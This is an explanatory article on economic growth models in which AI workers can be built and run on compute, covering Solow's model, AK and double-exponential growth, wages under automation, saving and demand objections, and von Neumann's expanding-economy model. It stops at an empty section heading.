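# Growth models that treat AI as labor that can be built, copied and run on compute

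## Why growth models treat labor as the limit, and what copyable workers change

Growth theory explains why economic output rises over time and how fast. Most of its models start from two inputs, capital and labor. Capital is the stock of machines, buildings and other equipment that people have made for use in production, and labor is the work people do. A society can add to its capital by investing part of its output, but it cannot order more workers the way it orders more machines. In a smaller family of models, an AI system, with a robot body where the job needs one, does the work of one person, and a society can build as many of these AI workers as it can afford. Growth behaves very differently in these models because labor is no longer the limit it is in standard theory.

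### Production functions

A production function gives the output an economy gets from any combination of inputs. A toy economy in which 100 workers with 100 machines make 100 units of output a year could have the function Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where Y is output, K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. If competition leads each input to earn what one more unit of it would add to output, the exponents equal the shares of income, so the owners of machines receive a third (the capital share) and workers receive two-thirds (the labor share). *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of the field, puts the capital share in the developed world at about a third and roughly constant over time.

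If the toy economy doubles both inputs, output doubles to 200. This property is called constant returns to scale. Trammell and Korinek defend it with a thought experiment in which the earth is duplicated, with all its people and machines, and output presumably doubles too. But the second earth also brings more farmland and mines, which a real economy does not get when it doubles its machines and workers. Inputs that investment can increase, such as machines, are called accumulable factors, and those it cannot, such as farmland and mines, are called fixed factors.

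If the number of workers stays at 100 and only the number of machines grows, a second hundred machines raises output from 100 to 126. Doubling output to 200 takes 800 machines, eight times the original number. Each new machine adds less than the one before because the same 100 workers have to run all of them, a pattern called diminishing returns to capital.

How fast returns diminish depends on how well machines can replace workers, which the elasticity of substitution measures. If machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to labor and firms respond by raising the ratio of machines to workers by 0.5 percent, the elasticity is 0.5. If they raise it by 2 percent, the elasticity is 2. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because people buy them in equal numbers whatever their relative price. The Cobb-Douglas production function has an elasticity of exactly one. Inputs with an elasticity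 above one are called gross substitutes, and those with an elasticity below one are called gross complements.

Growth depends heavily on whether the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is above or below one. A more general function for output is Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where K is machines, L is workers, and ρ equals (elasticity − 1) / elasticity. Suppose the number of workers stays at 100 while the number of machines rises from 100 to 10,000. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises from 100 to 198, and no number of machines will take it past 200. With an elasticity of 2, output rises to 3,025, and each further machine adds at least a quarter of a unit, however many there already are.

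The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor seems to be low in real economies. The revised version of Trammell and Korinek's survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), takes it to be no greater than one today. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the same idea to tasks instead of whole inputs. When tasks are gross complements, production has "weak links", meaning that the tasks that still need people hold output back however cheap the automated ones become.

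### Why saving runs out of force

The standard account of growth goes back to the American economist Robert Solow. In 1956 Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, supposed that a society saves a constant fraction s of its output and turns it into capital, while the labor force grows at a rate n that nothing in the economy affects. Capital per worker then changes by

s × (output per worker) − n × (capital per worker).

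The first term is new capital, and the second is the capital needed just to equip new workers. With diminishing returns, the first term grows more slowly than the second as capital per worker rises, so the two eventually become equal. From then on, output grows only as fast as the labor force, so output per worker stays constant.

The toy economy does the same with a fixed workforce if its machines wear out. Suppose it saves 20 percent of output and loses 5 percent of its machines a year. In the first year it saves 20 units, replaces 5 machines and adds 15. The additions eventually shrink, because each new machine raises output by less and more machines need replacing. At 800 machines, output is 200 and saving is 40, which is just enough to replace the machines that wear out, so growth stops. Doubling the saving rate to 40 percent adds a few more decades of growth before output levels off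 again at about 283.

Three decades later, Solow (1987) summed up the result in *Growth Theory and After*. A country that saves more ends up richer and grows faster for a while, but the permanent growth of output per unit of labor "depends entirely on the rate of technological progress in the broadest sense."

Technology can sustain growth despite limited labor when it makes each worker more productive. If every worker becomes 2 percent more productive each year, the effect is like a workforce growing by 2 percent, and machines and output can grow at the same rate. Trammell and Korinek put actual growth in worker productivity in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution at about 2 percent a year. When the elasticity of substitution is below one, better machines alone can't sustain growth, because they only add to the input that is already plentiful. Saving still amplifies the effect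 of technical progress. Aghion and colleagues show that in the Cobb-Douglas case, growth per person equals the growth of general productivity divided by one minus the capital share. With a capital share of a third, technical progress of 1 percent a year raises output per person by 1.5 percent a year.

These conclusions don't hold for every production function. Solow's 1956 paper works through several possible functions, including one where the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is two, so the amount an extra machine adds to output never falls below some minimum. Solow found that if the saving rate times that minimum exceeds the growth rate of the labor force, capital per worker and income per head rise indefinitely, even without technical progress.

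Solow and Paul Samuelson had proved in 1953 that an economy with constant returns has a path of balanced growth, but some cases in Solow's 1956 model have none. In a footnote to the 1956 paper, Solow explains that the theorem assumed every commodity helps to produce every other, whereas in his model "capital cannot be used to produce labor."

### When investment can produce workers

Copyable workers remove that restriction. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, describe artificial labor as labor-like in production and capital-like in accumulation: it does tasks that would otherwise need a person, but firms can build it, own it and expand it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, write the change as an equation for the workforce, human and digital together:

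change in L = s × f × Y / c − δ × L.

Here f is the share of investment that goes into AI workers, c is the cost of one AI worker, and δ is the rate at which they wear out. Solow's model takes the path of the workforce as given, but this equation has output, Y, on the right-hand side, so more output means more workers next year.

Suppose that in the toy economy an AI worker costs one unit of output, the same as a machine. A machine and an AI worker together cost two units and make one unit a year. An economy built of such pairs that saves 20 percent of its output adds 10 percent to its stock each year, loses 5 percent to wear, and so grows by 5 percent a year without better technology. Returns to machines no longer diminish, because each new machine comes with an AI worker to run it. A higher saving rate now also raises growth permanently. If the economy saves 40 percent, it grows by 15 percent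 a year. Economists call this AK growth, after the equation in which output is proportional to the capital stock.

Price matters as much as copyability, though, because even machines that can do every job won't sustain growth if they are too expensive to build relative to what they produce. If the AI worker cost four units, a pair would cost five, and investing the same 20 percent of output would add only 4 percent a year to the stock, all of which would be lost to wear.

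The saving rate can also change. Edhan and Hellman point out that human workers supply part of the saving that pays for automation, so automation that cuts their income too quickly can undermine its own funding. In their model, growth in artificial labor always increases the saving that comes from machines, but it can raise or lower human workers' income, depending on how easily the two kinds of labor replace each other.

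### Robots, programs and emulated brains

Three versions of the AI worker recur in this literature, and they differ in what an investor actually has to build.

A robot is the most literal kind of copyable worker. Trammell and Korinek give a model in which owners divide their capital between ordinary equipment and robots that do a person's job. Robots that can do everything may exist for years before anyone wants them, because they are worth building only when people are scarce enough relative to equipment. In the toy economy, a robot that costs as much as four machines pays for itself once there are more than two machines per human worker. Rising wages can therefore lead to automation even if robots stop improving.

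Adding AI workers requires building computing capacity, or compute, measured in operations per second. Training a model uses compute to adjust a very large set of numbers, over and over, until the model performs well on its training data. This is expensive, but it produces a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Running the model, also called inference, uses compute for as long as the model is working. A thousand copies working at once need a thousand times the running compute of one, so the accumulable factor is the chips and data centers. If one AI worker needs 10^15 operations per second, a data center with 10^18 can run a thousand of them. If better software halves the compute needed for the same work, the same chips can run two thousand.

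The word "compute" causes some confusion because it can mean the compute used to run AI, to train it, or to conduct experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of automated AI research, uses the word only for the first, though a shortage of either of the others could hold progress back even if there were plenty of AI researchers. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes compute from the knowledge of how to use it. In that paper, artificial general intelligence is the knowledge of how to turn compute into any kind of useful work, and compute is what the work uses up. For physical jobs, Restrepo treats compute as a bundle of computation and energy, with the computer controlling machinery.

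An emulated brain is also a program that runs on compute, but its design comes from a person's brain. The economist Robin Hanson modeled this possibility early, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He defines an "upload" as a computer simulation of the neuronal connections observed in one particular human brain. If the scan and simulation were accurate enough, the upload could do any mental task the original could. His model uses Solow's framework but defines labor as humans plus machines intelligent enough to replace them, whether uploads or other AI.

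Emulation is far behind in practice. In 2026, researchers released a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system that covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system of adult male fruit fly*. Enthusiasts soon had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026) examined how these demonstrations worked in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies." Most of the demonstrations whose source Mineault could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

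### Three ways to grow

"Explosive growth" can refer to paths that differ greatly in the long run. Under exponential growth, the growth rate stays constant, as in the toy economy of machines and AI workers. Under double-exponential growth, the rate rises exponentially. Trammell and Korinek get this path when machines can do all the work and technology also improves their productivity at a steady rate, so the number of robots doubles in one year, triples in the next, and so on. Under hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with the level of output or technology, which reaches infinity at a finite date in the equations. This possibility arises mainly when AI workers also produce new ideas.

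All three paths in the table start at 100 and initially grow by 5 percent a year, compounded continuously. The growth rate then rises by 5 percent a year on the double-exponential path and in proportion to output on the hyperbolic path.

| Year | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 165 | 191 | 200 |
| 15 | 212 | 306 | 400 |
| 19 | 259 | 488 | 2,000 |
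| 19.9 | 270 | 550 | 20,000 |
| 20 | 272 | 557 | no finite value |
| 40 | 739 | about 59,500 | – |

For the first ten years the two faster paths are nearly the same, so they are hard to tell apart in noisy data. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that modelers have mixed them up for a different reason, which is that their usual equation can't produce double-exponential growth. That equation makes the speed of improvement proportional to a power of the current level. A power of one gives exponential growth, and any higher power gives hyperbolic growth. Double-exponential growth requires another form of equation, such as one where speed is proportional to the level times its logarithm.

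The infinity is a property of the equation, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach it. A hyperbola might still fit a stretch of history better than an exponential does, until a factor the model leaves out becomes dominant.

### Where evidence can come from

Theory can show which assumptions lead to which of these paths, but not what an AI worker costs or how fast machines wear out. Input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, come closer to real numbers. Economists can use them to calculate how fast an economy could expand if it reinvested all its output, provided that today's methods of production carry over. Measurements of compute cover the number of chips and their operations per second. Converting these into a number of AI workers also requires an estimate of how much compute one person's job takes. Simulations can follow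 training, running and investment together when the algebra becomes unmanageable, but their results depend on the accuracy of the input figures. National accounts, the official statistics of output, investment and income, cover only the past, so they would show an economy of copyable workers only after firms had begun to build it.

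## Output that grows with the stock of machines: the simplest model

The simplest growth model with copyable workers lets machines do everything people do. Annual output is

Y = A × K + B × L,

where K is the number of machines, L is the fixed number of human workers, A is what one machine makes in a year and B is what one person makes. A "machine" here includes any AI worker needed to run it. Machines and people are perfect substitutes, so an extra machine adds A whether there are ten others or ten million. Trammell and Korinek start from this equation in the 2025 revision of their survey, which appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. If a machine costs one unit of output, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

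Suppose society saves a fraction s of output and turns it into machines, while a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year. The stock of machines then grows at the rate

s × A − δ + s × B × L / K.

The last term comes from saving out of what people produce. It shrinks as K rises, because L stays the same, so growth settles at s × A − δ. The labor share, which is B × L divided by total output, falls toward zero.

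For example, take an economy with one machine that makes one unit a year and a human workforce that also makes one unit in total. It saves 25 percent of output and loses 5 percent of its machines a year, so its long-run growth rate is 0.25 × 1 − 0.05, or 20 percent. With continuous compounding, it develops like this:

| Year | Machines | Output | Growth of output (percent) | Labor share (percent) |
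|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 22.5 | 50 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 20.9 | 17 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 16.4 | 20.3 | 6.1 |
| 15 | 43.9 | 44.9 | 20.1 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 121.6 | 122.6 | 20.0 | 0.8 |

Wages don't change. The workforce earns one unit in year 0 and still earns one unit in year 20, when that is less than 1% of output.

Machines that produce too little won't sustain growth, and neither will the overpriced AI workers of the previous section. In this example, growth is exponential only if A exceeds 0.2. If A were 0.1, the economy would level off at ten machines and two units of output, and workers would keep half of the income.

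So far the model has held technology, A, constant. If A instead rises by 2 percent a year, the growth rate of the stock of machines, s × A − δ, goes from 20 percent at the start to 32 percent after 20 years and 51 percent after 40. The stock is then three times as large as it would be with constant A after 20 years, and about 190 times as large after 40. This is double-exponential growth. Trammell and Korinek give a reason to expect A to rise. While labor is the bottleneck, inventors tend to earn more by making workers more productive, but once machines can replace workers, it pays better to improve the machines.

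### When robots become worth building

In Trammell and Korinek's model of equipment and robots, mentioned in the previous section, the point at which robots become worth building follows from comparing what each use of capital adds to output. The economy starts out as an ordinary Cobb-Douglas one. Let α be the exponent on equipment, and let one unit of capital make θ robots. One more unit of equipment adds α × Y / K to output. The same unit spent on robots adds θ workers, each worth (1 − α) × Y / L. Robots are therefore the better investment once

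K / L > α / ((1 − α) × θ).

When α is one third, this gives the earlier threshold of two machines per worker for a robot that costs as much as four machines, and a threshold of 20 for one that costs as much as 40. If ordinary technical progress raises capital per worker by 2 percent a year, going from two machines per worker to 20 takes about 115 years. Since rising wages eventually make even the expensive robot worthwhile, Trammell and Korinek infer that full automation will probably come at some point if it is possible at any price. This inference assumes that technical progress continues until then.

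Past the threshold, owners keep equipment and robots in balance, and output again becomes a constant times K plus a constant times L. Growth may still not last. The toy economy of the previous section has 100 workers, saves 20 percent of output and loses 5 percent of its capital a year. If each robot takes as much capital as four machines, the economy starts building robots when it has 200 machines. From then on, each extra unit of capital adds 0.21 units of output a year, of which the economy saves 0.042, less than the 0.05 lost to wear. Growth therefore stops, though at an output of about 525 instead of 200. Lasting growth would require a saving rate above 24 percent or further technical progress.

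### If only machine-building is automated

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, trace this kind of growth to what they call self-replication, meaning that robots with enough equipment can produce more robot services than they use up. Such growth doesn't require machines to replace people everywhere.

In the main example, equipment and labor combine to make robot services with an elasticity of substitution of one half. Even with unlimited equipment, a unit of labor then yields at most two units of robot services. A robot that does half as much work as a person, or less, can at best replace itself, so nobody ever automates robot production. Income per person stops growing, and workers keep half of it. If a robot does more than half of a person's work, robots can multiply without people. If savers are patient enough, income then grows without limit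 and the labor share goes to zero. Machines can therefore drive growth even when equipment is a poor substitute for labor within an industry, as it is here in robot production.

Trammell and Korinek use a related case to show that fast growth can leave the labor share unchanged. Machines build machines without human help, but making consumer goods still takes both people and machines, combined in a Cobb-Douglas production function. With the numbers from the table and an exponent of a third on machines, the machine stock grows by 20 percent a year and consumption by 6.7 percent. Wages grow as fast as consumption, and workers continue to receive two-thirds of consumer spending.

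The labor share stays constant only if the elasticity in the consumer industries is exactly one. If it were higher, the share would fall, and if it were lower, consumption would grow only as fast as workers became more productive, however many machines there were. Trammell and Korinek set the case aside for this reason.

Some industries may always need people. Ray and Mookherjee suggest live music and handmade pottery as possible examples. Such goods become ever more expensive relative to automated ones. In the long run the labor share can't exceed the share of spending that goes to these industries, so it stays substantial only if people keep spending a substantial part of their growing incomes on them. It still falls to zero if buyers turn away from these goods as prices rise. The next section covers von Neumann's model, which deals more generally with economies that make many goods.

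### Wages when machines multiply

Wages can rise even as labor's share of output falls, if output grows fast enough. Under perfect substitution, however, wages stay at B and rise only if people become more productive.

If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for workers, wages can rise a lot. In the previous section's example, with an elasticity of two and 100 workers, going from 100 to 10,000 machines raised output from 100 to 3,025. The wage, meaning what one more worker would add to output, rises from 0.5 to 2.75, while the labor share falls from 50 percent to 9. Trammell and Korinek show that, with constant returns and only two inputs, more capital never lowers the wage. They compare robots to immigrants. If the immigrants have exactly the same skills as the natives, wages return to their old level once the capital stock has caught up, and if their skills differ, natives as a group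 gain. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, gets a similar result in a model with separate stocks of AI and physical capital. Better AI raises wages in that model unless the elasticity between AI and labor exceeds a threshold, which Yango places well above the usual estimates.

Wages can still fall when capital shifts into robots from the machines people work with. Hoon (2019), in *Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines*, assumes that owners can instantly convert existing machines into robots. Suppose the toy economy has stopped growing, with 800 machines, 100 workers and an output of 200, and owners then become able to convert each machine into one robot. They convert 500, the number at which machines and robots earn the same return. Output rises to 476, but the number of machines per worker, counting robots as workers,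 falls from 8 to 0.5, and the wage falls from 1.33 to 0.53. In Hoon's model the wage stays at its new level permanently, because owners add robots and machines in fixed proportion as the economy grows.

Workers do better if robots make them more productive instead of replacing them. Hoon finds that in that case the wage may still drop at first, but then grows steadily even without technical progress, and the labor share settles at a positive level. Hoon also expects buildings and other structures that owners can't turn into robots to raise wages somewhat.

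Cheaper robots can keep pushing wages down after adoption. In Trammell and Korinek's model with equipment and robots, doubling the number of robots that a unit of capital makes lowers the wage by 21 percent if α is a third and general productivity stays the same. With that α, wages rise only if general productivity grows more than a third as fast as robot productivity. These results all leave out land and other fixed factors, which make the outlook for wages worse.

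### The race between automation and capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages change during the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much compute a machine needs for each. The automation frontier moves up this ranking over time. People can do every task, but capital can do only those below the frontier. The tasks are gross complements.

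Early automation raises wages in this model because capital takes over the easier tasks and people concentrate on the rest, whose output is scarce. But as automation advances, the same number of people crowd into fewer tasks. When the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks reaches the ratio of capital to labor, some people have to go back to automated tasks and compete with machines directly. From then on, a worker earns the same as a unit of capital.

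In one illustration, Korinek and Suh assume ten units of capital per worker, so the turning point comes when machines can do 10/11 of tasks, or 91 percent. Wages rise until about 83 percent of tasks are automated, then fall by about 85 percent before the turning point. At that stage there are still tasks that machines can't do, but too few to keep labor scarce.

Saving delays the turning point, because more capital per worker means that machines can take over more tasks before labor loses its advantage. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. With the values they use in their simulations, capital grows by 18 percent a year in the long run as automation approaches completion. If there are always some tasks left, the speed of automation decides what happens to wages:

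| Remaining tasks automated each year | Wages in the long run |
|---|---|
| up to 9 percent | grow, and faster automation makes them grow faster |
| 9 to 18 percent | grow more slowly than output |
| over 18 percent | fall to what a unit of capital earns, and stay there |

At 1 percent a year, close to what Korinek and Suh treat as business as usual, output and wages grow by about 2 percent. If all tasks are automated within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If the transition takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large block of tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones, and wages collapse but start growing again around year 9, once capital has caught up. A later overview, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), also concludes that wages may decline even if full automation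 never happens.

The initial rise in wages is the more reliable part of this result. Trammell and Korinek agree that a little more automation would raise wages today, but they question how precisely anyone can predict the wage after full automation. Economists can't use today's data to estimate separately how productive workers are and how much weight their work has in production. Different combinations of the two fit the same data but imply different wages once machines can do everything.

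### Would people keep saving?

All the growth rates above depend on the saving rate, which might fall. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to go without today. Economists describe this with a condition for how fast a household wants its consumption to grow:

growth = (return on saving − discount rate) / η.

The discount rate measures impatience, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With η at 2, an extra unit is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and with η at 10 it is worth about a thousandth as much. In the simplest model the return is A − δ, so the condition gives both the growth rate and the saving rate needed for it. The table uses 5 percent depreciation and a 4 percent discount rate.

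| η | Growth if A = 1 | Saving if A = 1 | Growth if A = 0.3 | Saving if A = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.5% | 50.5% | 10.5% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 18.2% | 23.2% | 4.2% | 30.7% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 23.7% |

A strong preference for smooth consumption slows growth a lot but doesn't stop it as long as the return exceeds the discount rate. If A keeps rising, the saving rate approaches 1/η rather than zero. Trammell and Korinek find that growth then stays double-exponential unless η rises without limit, and fast enough, as people get richer.

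The objection is stronger against particular forecasts. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent growth comes from this condition, with A at 0.5, depreciation at 10 percent, a discount rate of 4 percent and η at 2. That rate requires people to save 56 percent of output. If they saved 20 percent, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider in line with past saving in Western countries, the same economy wouldn't grow in the long run, because yearly investment would be 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent of the capital stock, just enough to offset depreciation.

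With less saving, AI workers also have to be cheaper to sustain the same growth rate. Using US figures for capital and labor, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that a 20 percent saving rate supports growth of 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs no more than about $15,000. By their formula, halving the saving rate would lower that limit to about $5,600.

Growth also depends on who saves. If workers save a quarter of their wages and owners spend everything their machines earn, the economy in the first table stops growing at five machines, because savings from a fixed wage bill can cover only a fixed amount of wear. Lasting growth requires reinvesting income from the machines. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly off capital currently save more than people who live off wages, so automation could raise saving by shifting income toward owners. It could also lower saving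 if most owners are retirees spending down their wealth.

The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which saving collapses. Young people save for retirement out of their wages, and some of them write software for a living. When software becomes more durable, old code competes with new programmers, so wages fall, and saving falls with them. In one simulation with a low propensity to save, national income rises by 7.8 percent at first but ends up 4.2 percent below its starting level, with 65 percent less capital. With a high propensity to save, people end up permanently better off. Imas points out that governments and pension funds would have plenty of time to respond, because each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years.

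### Who would buy the output?

Another common objection is that workers without wages can't buy what the machines make. In Imas's numerical example, workers spend 90 percent of each extra unit of income, owners spend 20 percent, and some baseline consumption doesn't depend on income. Output is 100 when workers receive 60 percent of income. When their share falls to 5 percent, output drops to about 52, even though cheaper goods raise baseline consumption slightly and the economy could produce far more than before.

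This result depends on what happens to the money that owners save. In Imas's basic version, it drops out of the economy. In the simplest growth model, it is spent on machines, which adds to demand just as spending on food does. Imas therefore adds investment in a second version, but output can still fall if interest rates can't drop far enough for firms to want to invest everything that owners save. Keeping output at 100 would then require investing more than half of it, which Imas considers unrealistic without many more profitable projects.

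Yet Korinek and Suh's fast-growing economy invests 56 percent of its output. Machines in their model keep earning the same high return however many there are, so interest rates rise and never get near a floor. That return is real only if somebody eventually wants the products, though. Owners could spend decades building machines that build more machines, but they would have little reason to if they already had everything they would ever want. In that case η would also rise without limit, so the saving and demand objections both depend on whether rich owners run out of things to want.

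Imas doubts that they would. People have repeatedly found new things to buy, such as air conditioning and international travel, and AI could add more. Imas also expects the labor share to fall gradually and governments to step in before output could shrink. Imas therefore considers negative growth unlikely, though weak demand could make growth slower than most forecasts. One reader replied that somebody has to make the automatic harvesters, so wages wouldn't disappear as quickly as the argument assumes. That reply no longer applies once machines also make the harvesters. Imas's preferred remedy, a public investment fund that pays every citizen a share of the machines' income, would still work then, because it would give former workers money to spend while keeping part of that income invested.

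## Machines that produce machines: von Neumann's growth model

In the simplest model, growth depends on how many machines one machine can build in a year, but no real machine builds copies of itself. A robot factory needs presses and power lines, the makers of presses need robots, and each industry can keep expanding only if its suppliers do too. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast such a network of industries can grow as a whole. He presented his model at Princeton in 1932 and published it in German a few years later. Most economists know it from the 1945 English translation, *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*.

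Nicholas Kaldor, the economist who arranged the translation, recalled that von Neumann thought the theory of the time made too much of how one input can replace another and too little of how industries help each other expand (Kurz and Salvadori 2004, *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu*). Von Neumann's model has no elasticity of substitution. Each production method uses its inputs in fixed proportions, and an economy changes the proportions only by switching methods.

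### Goods and processes

Von Neumann describes production as a list of processes. A process takes in fixed amounts of certain goods at the start of a period, say a year, and delivers fixed amounts of goods at the end. Doubling its scale doubles both. A durable machine goes in new and comes out a year older, and von Neumann counts the older machine as a different good. He splits the two-year construction of a factory into two one-year processes, with the half-built factory as the output of the first and an input to the second.

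Suppose there are only two goods, robots and equipment, and neither wears out. To make one unit of either good a year, a firm needs 0.5 robots and 1 unit of equipment in place.

| Process | Robots in | Equipment in | Robots out | Equipment out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build robots | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Build equipment | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The two "in" columns form the input matrix and the two "out" columns the output matrix. An economy with 300 robots and 600 units of equipment can make a combined total of 600 new robots and units of equipment a year. If it makes 200 robots and 400 units of equipment, it ends the year with 500 robots and 1,000 units of equipment. Both stocks have grown by the same proportion, so the economy can repeat the process on a larger scale. Its growth factor is 5/3, or 67 percent growth a year.

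Other mixes produce slower growth. If half of the new units are robots, the number of robots doubles in the first year, but equipment grows by only 50 percent. Some robots then stand idle for lack of equipment, and an economy that keeps to this mix grows by 50 percent a year. The scarcest good limits growth, so the best mix makes the slowest-growing good grow as fast as possible.

### Why growth equals interest

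Von Neumann solved for prices and the interest rate together with the mix of production. His solution has to meet two conditions, in which the interest factor is one plus the interest rate:

for every good, total output ≥ growth factor × total input;

for every process, value of output ≤ interest factor × value of input.

A good in surplus has a price of zero. A process that can't earn the going interest rate shuts down, and competition prevents any process from earning more.

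If a robot costs twice as much as a unit of equipment, a robot builder starts the year with goods worth 2 and ends it with goods worth 4, a return of 100 percent. An equipment builder earns only 50 percent. Firms would switch to building robots, and the price of robots would fall. Returns are equal only when the two goods cost the same. Goods worth 1.5 then turn into goods worth 2.5, a return of 67 percent, which equals the growth rate.

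Von Neumann proved that the growth rate and the interest rate are equal for any number of goods and processes. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* has a short version of the argument. Since surplus goods are free, the economy's whole output is worth the growth factor times its whole input. Since loss-making processes don't run, that output is also worth the interest factor times the same input. The two factors are therefore equal, as long as the output is worth something.

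Proving that suitable prices and production levels exist is much harder. To do so, von Neumann had to generalize Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, and he noticed that the problem resembled one from his earlier work on games. HET Website describes the problem as a contest in which a producer picks the mix of processes that maximizes growth, while competition sets the prices that minimize interest. The highest growth factor that the technology allows equals the lowest interest factor at which no process earns an extra profit. Neither factor depends on how much capital the economy starts with.

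To ensure there was only one such growth factor, von Neumann assumed that every process uses or produces every good, if only in a tiny amount. Otherwise the economy might consist of separate parts with different growth rates. Thompson, Kemeny and Morgenstern (1956), in *A Generalization of the von Neumann Model of an Expanding Economy*, replaced this assumption with weaker ones, such as that every process uses some input and every good has a process that produces it.

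The solution also determines which methods firms use. Suppose engineers find a new method of building equipment that takes 1 robot and 0.4 units of equipment per unit of yearly output. It needs twice as many robots as the old method, but at the old prices it ties up goods worth 1.4 instead of 1.5. Firms adopt it, growth rises to 69 percent, and the old method now earns too little for firms to keep using it.

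### Workers as one more cost

Von Neumann counts what workers need to live on as an input to each process. He also assumes that labor and land "can be expanded in unlimited quantities" and that owners reinvest all income beyond workers' necessities.

For example, suppose a farm economy uses 1 ton of seed and 3 tons of food for the workers to produce 5 tons of grain. Four tons become five, so the economy grows by 25 percent a year. If the workers ate 4 tons, it wouldn't grow at all. The food workers eat therefore slows growth, but a shortage of workers never does, because von Neumann assumes that the 25 percent more workers needed each year will be available and will work for the same amount of food each.

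Kurz and Salvadori trace this idea to classical economists such as David Ricardo, who thought a growing economy produces the workers it needs. Solow's model, by contrast, takes the growth of the workforce as given.

Von Neumann's version describes a human economy poorly. No human population can grow by 25 percent a year. Wages also rise above the bare necessities when workers are scarce, and owners spend part of their income. The economist Kelvin Lancaster called the owners in the model "mere investing machines." Richard Goodwin, asked to report on the paper in the late 1930s, judged it totally unrealistic, a judgment he later considered the greatest intellectual mistake of his career. Tjalling Koopmans thought the paper was tremendously influential but that all of it, not just its treatment of labor, was "not very good economics." Kurz and Salvadori reject that criticism. Zalai (2003), in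 *The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium*, points out that von Neumann never offered the model as a complete picture of a real economy.

The model's assumptions about labor fit robots much better than they fit people. Kurz and Salvadori note that even for the classical economists, labor differed from other goods because no industry produced it. An industry does produce robots, and it can expand along with its suppliers. A robot's upkeep consists of electricity and spare parts, and it doesn't rise just because the economy has become richer.

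The assumptions about owners and land remain unrealistic. If owners took half of all new robots and equipment for their own use, growth in the two-good example would fall from 67 to 33 percent. The von Neumann growth rate is therefore an upper limit on growth for a given set of production methods.

Von Neumann later studied self-reproducing automata, a project separate from his growth model. He worked out the logic of a single machine that uses a stored description to build a copy of itself, and that copies the description as well. The growth model does not require such a machine. In the two-good example, robots and equipment together make more robots and equipment, even if no robot could build another one alone.

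### Finding the growth rate with an eigenvalue

With hundreds of goods, nobody could find the best mix by trial and error. If each good has only one production method, linear algebra gives the answer directly. The first step is to write down how much of each good a unit of yearly output ties up:

| Needed in place | Per unit of robot output | Per unit of equipment output |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 0.5 | 0.5 |
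| Equipment | 1 | 1 |

Call this matrix M, and let x be the list of yearly outputs. Then M × x is the list of stocks the economy needs. If every stock is to grow at the rate g, yearly output has to equal g times the stocks, so

M × x = (1/g) × x.

If multiplying a list by a matrix only scales the list by a number, the list is an eigenvector of the matrix and the number is its eigenvalue. In the example, producing 1 robot and 2 units of equipment a year requires 1.5 robots and 3 units of equipment in place, so the eigenvalue is 1.5 and g is 1/1.5, or 67 percent. The matrix's other eigenvalue is zero, but it belongs to a mix with a negative output. For larger matrices, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that the largest eigenvalue belongs to a mix with positive outputs if the industries depend on one another.

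Halving the number of robots needed lowers the eigenvalue to 1.25 and raises growth to 80 percent. Halving the equipment needed lowers it to 1 and raises growth to 100 percent. Saving equipment helps more because equipment makes up two-thirds of what the economy has to reproduce.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts by djbinder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, applies this method to official input-output tables. The calculation there also covers materials and wear:

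output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital in place.

If 10 percent of both goods wore out each year, growth in the two-good example would be 57 percent.

The series also considers how such an economy might start. Investors could put part of the ordinary economy's output into a sector staffed entirely by robots, which then reinvests everything it makes. Suppose the ordinary economy produces 100 units a year, and 1 percent of that goes to a robot sector that grows by 67 percent a year. After nine years, the robot sector has more than 100 units of capital. Investing 2 percent instead shortens this to seven years but doesn't change the sector's long-run growth rate.

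### What delays do to growth

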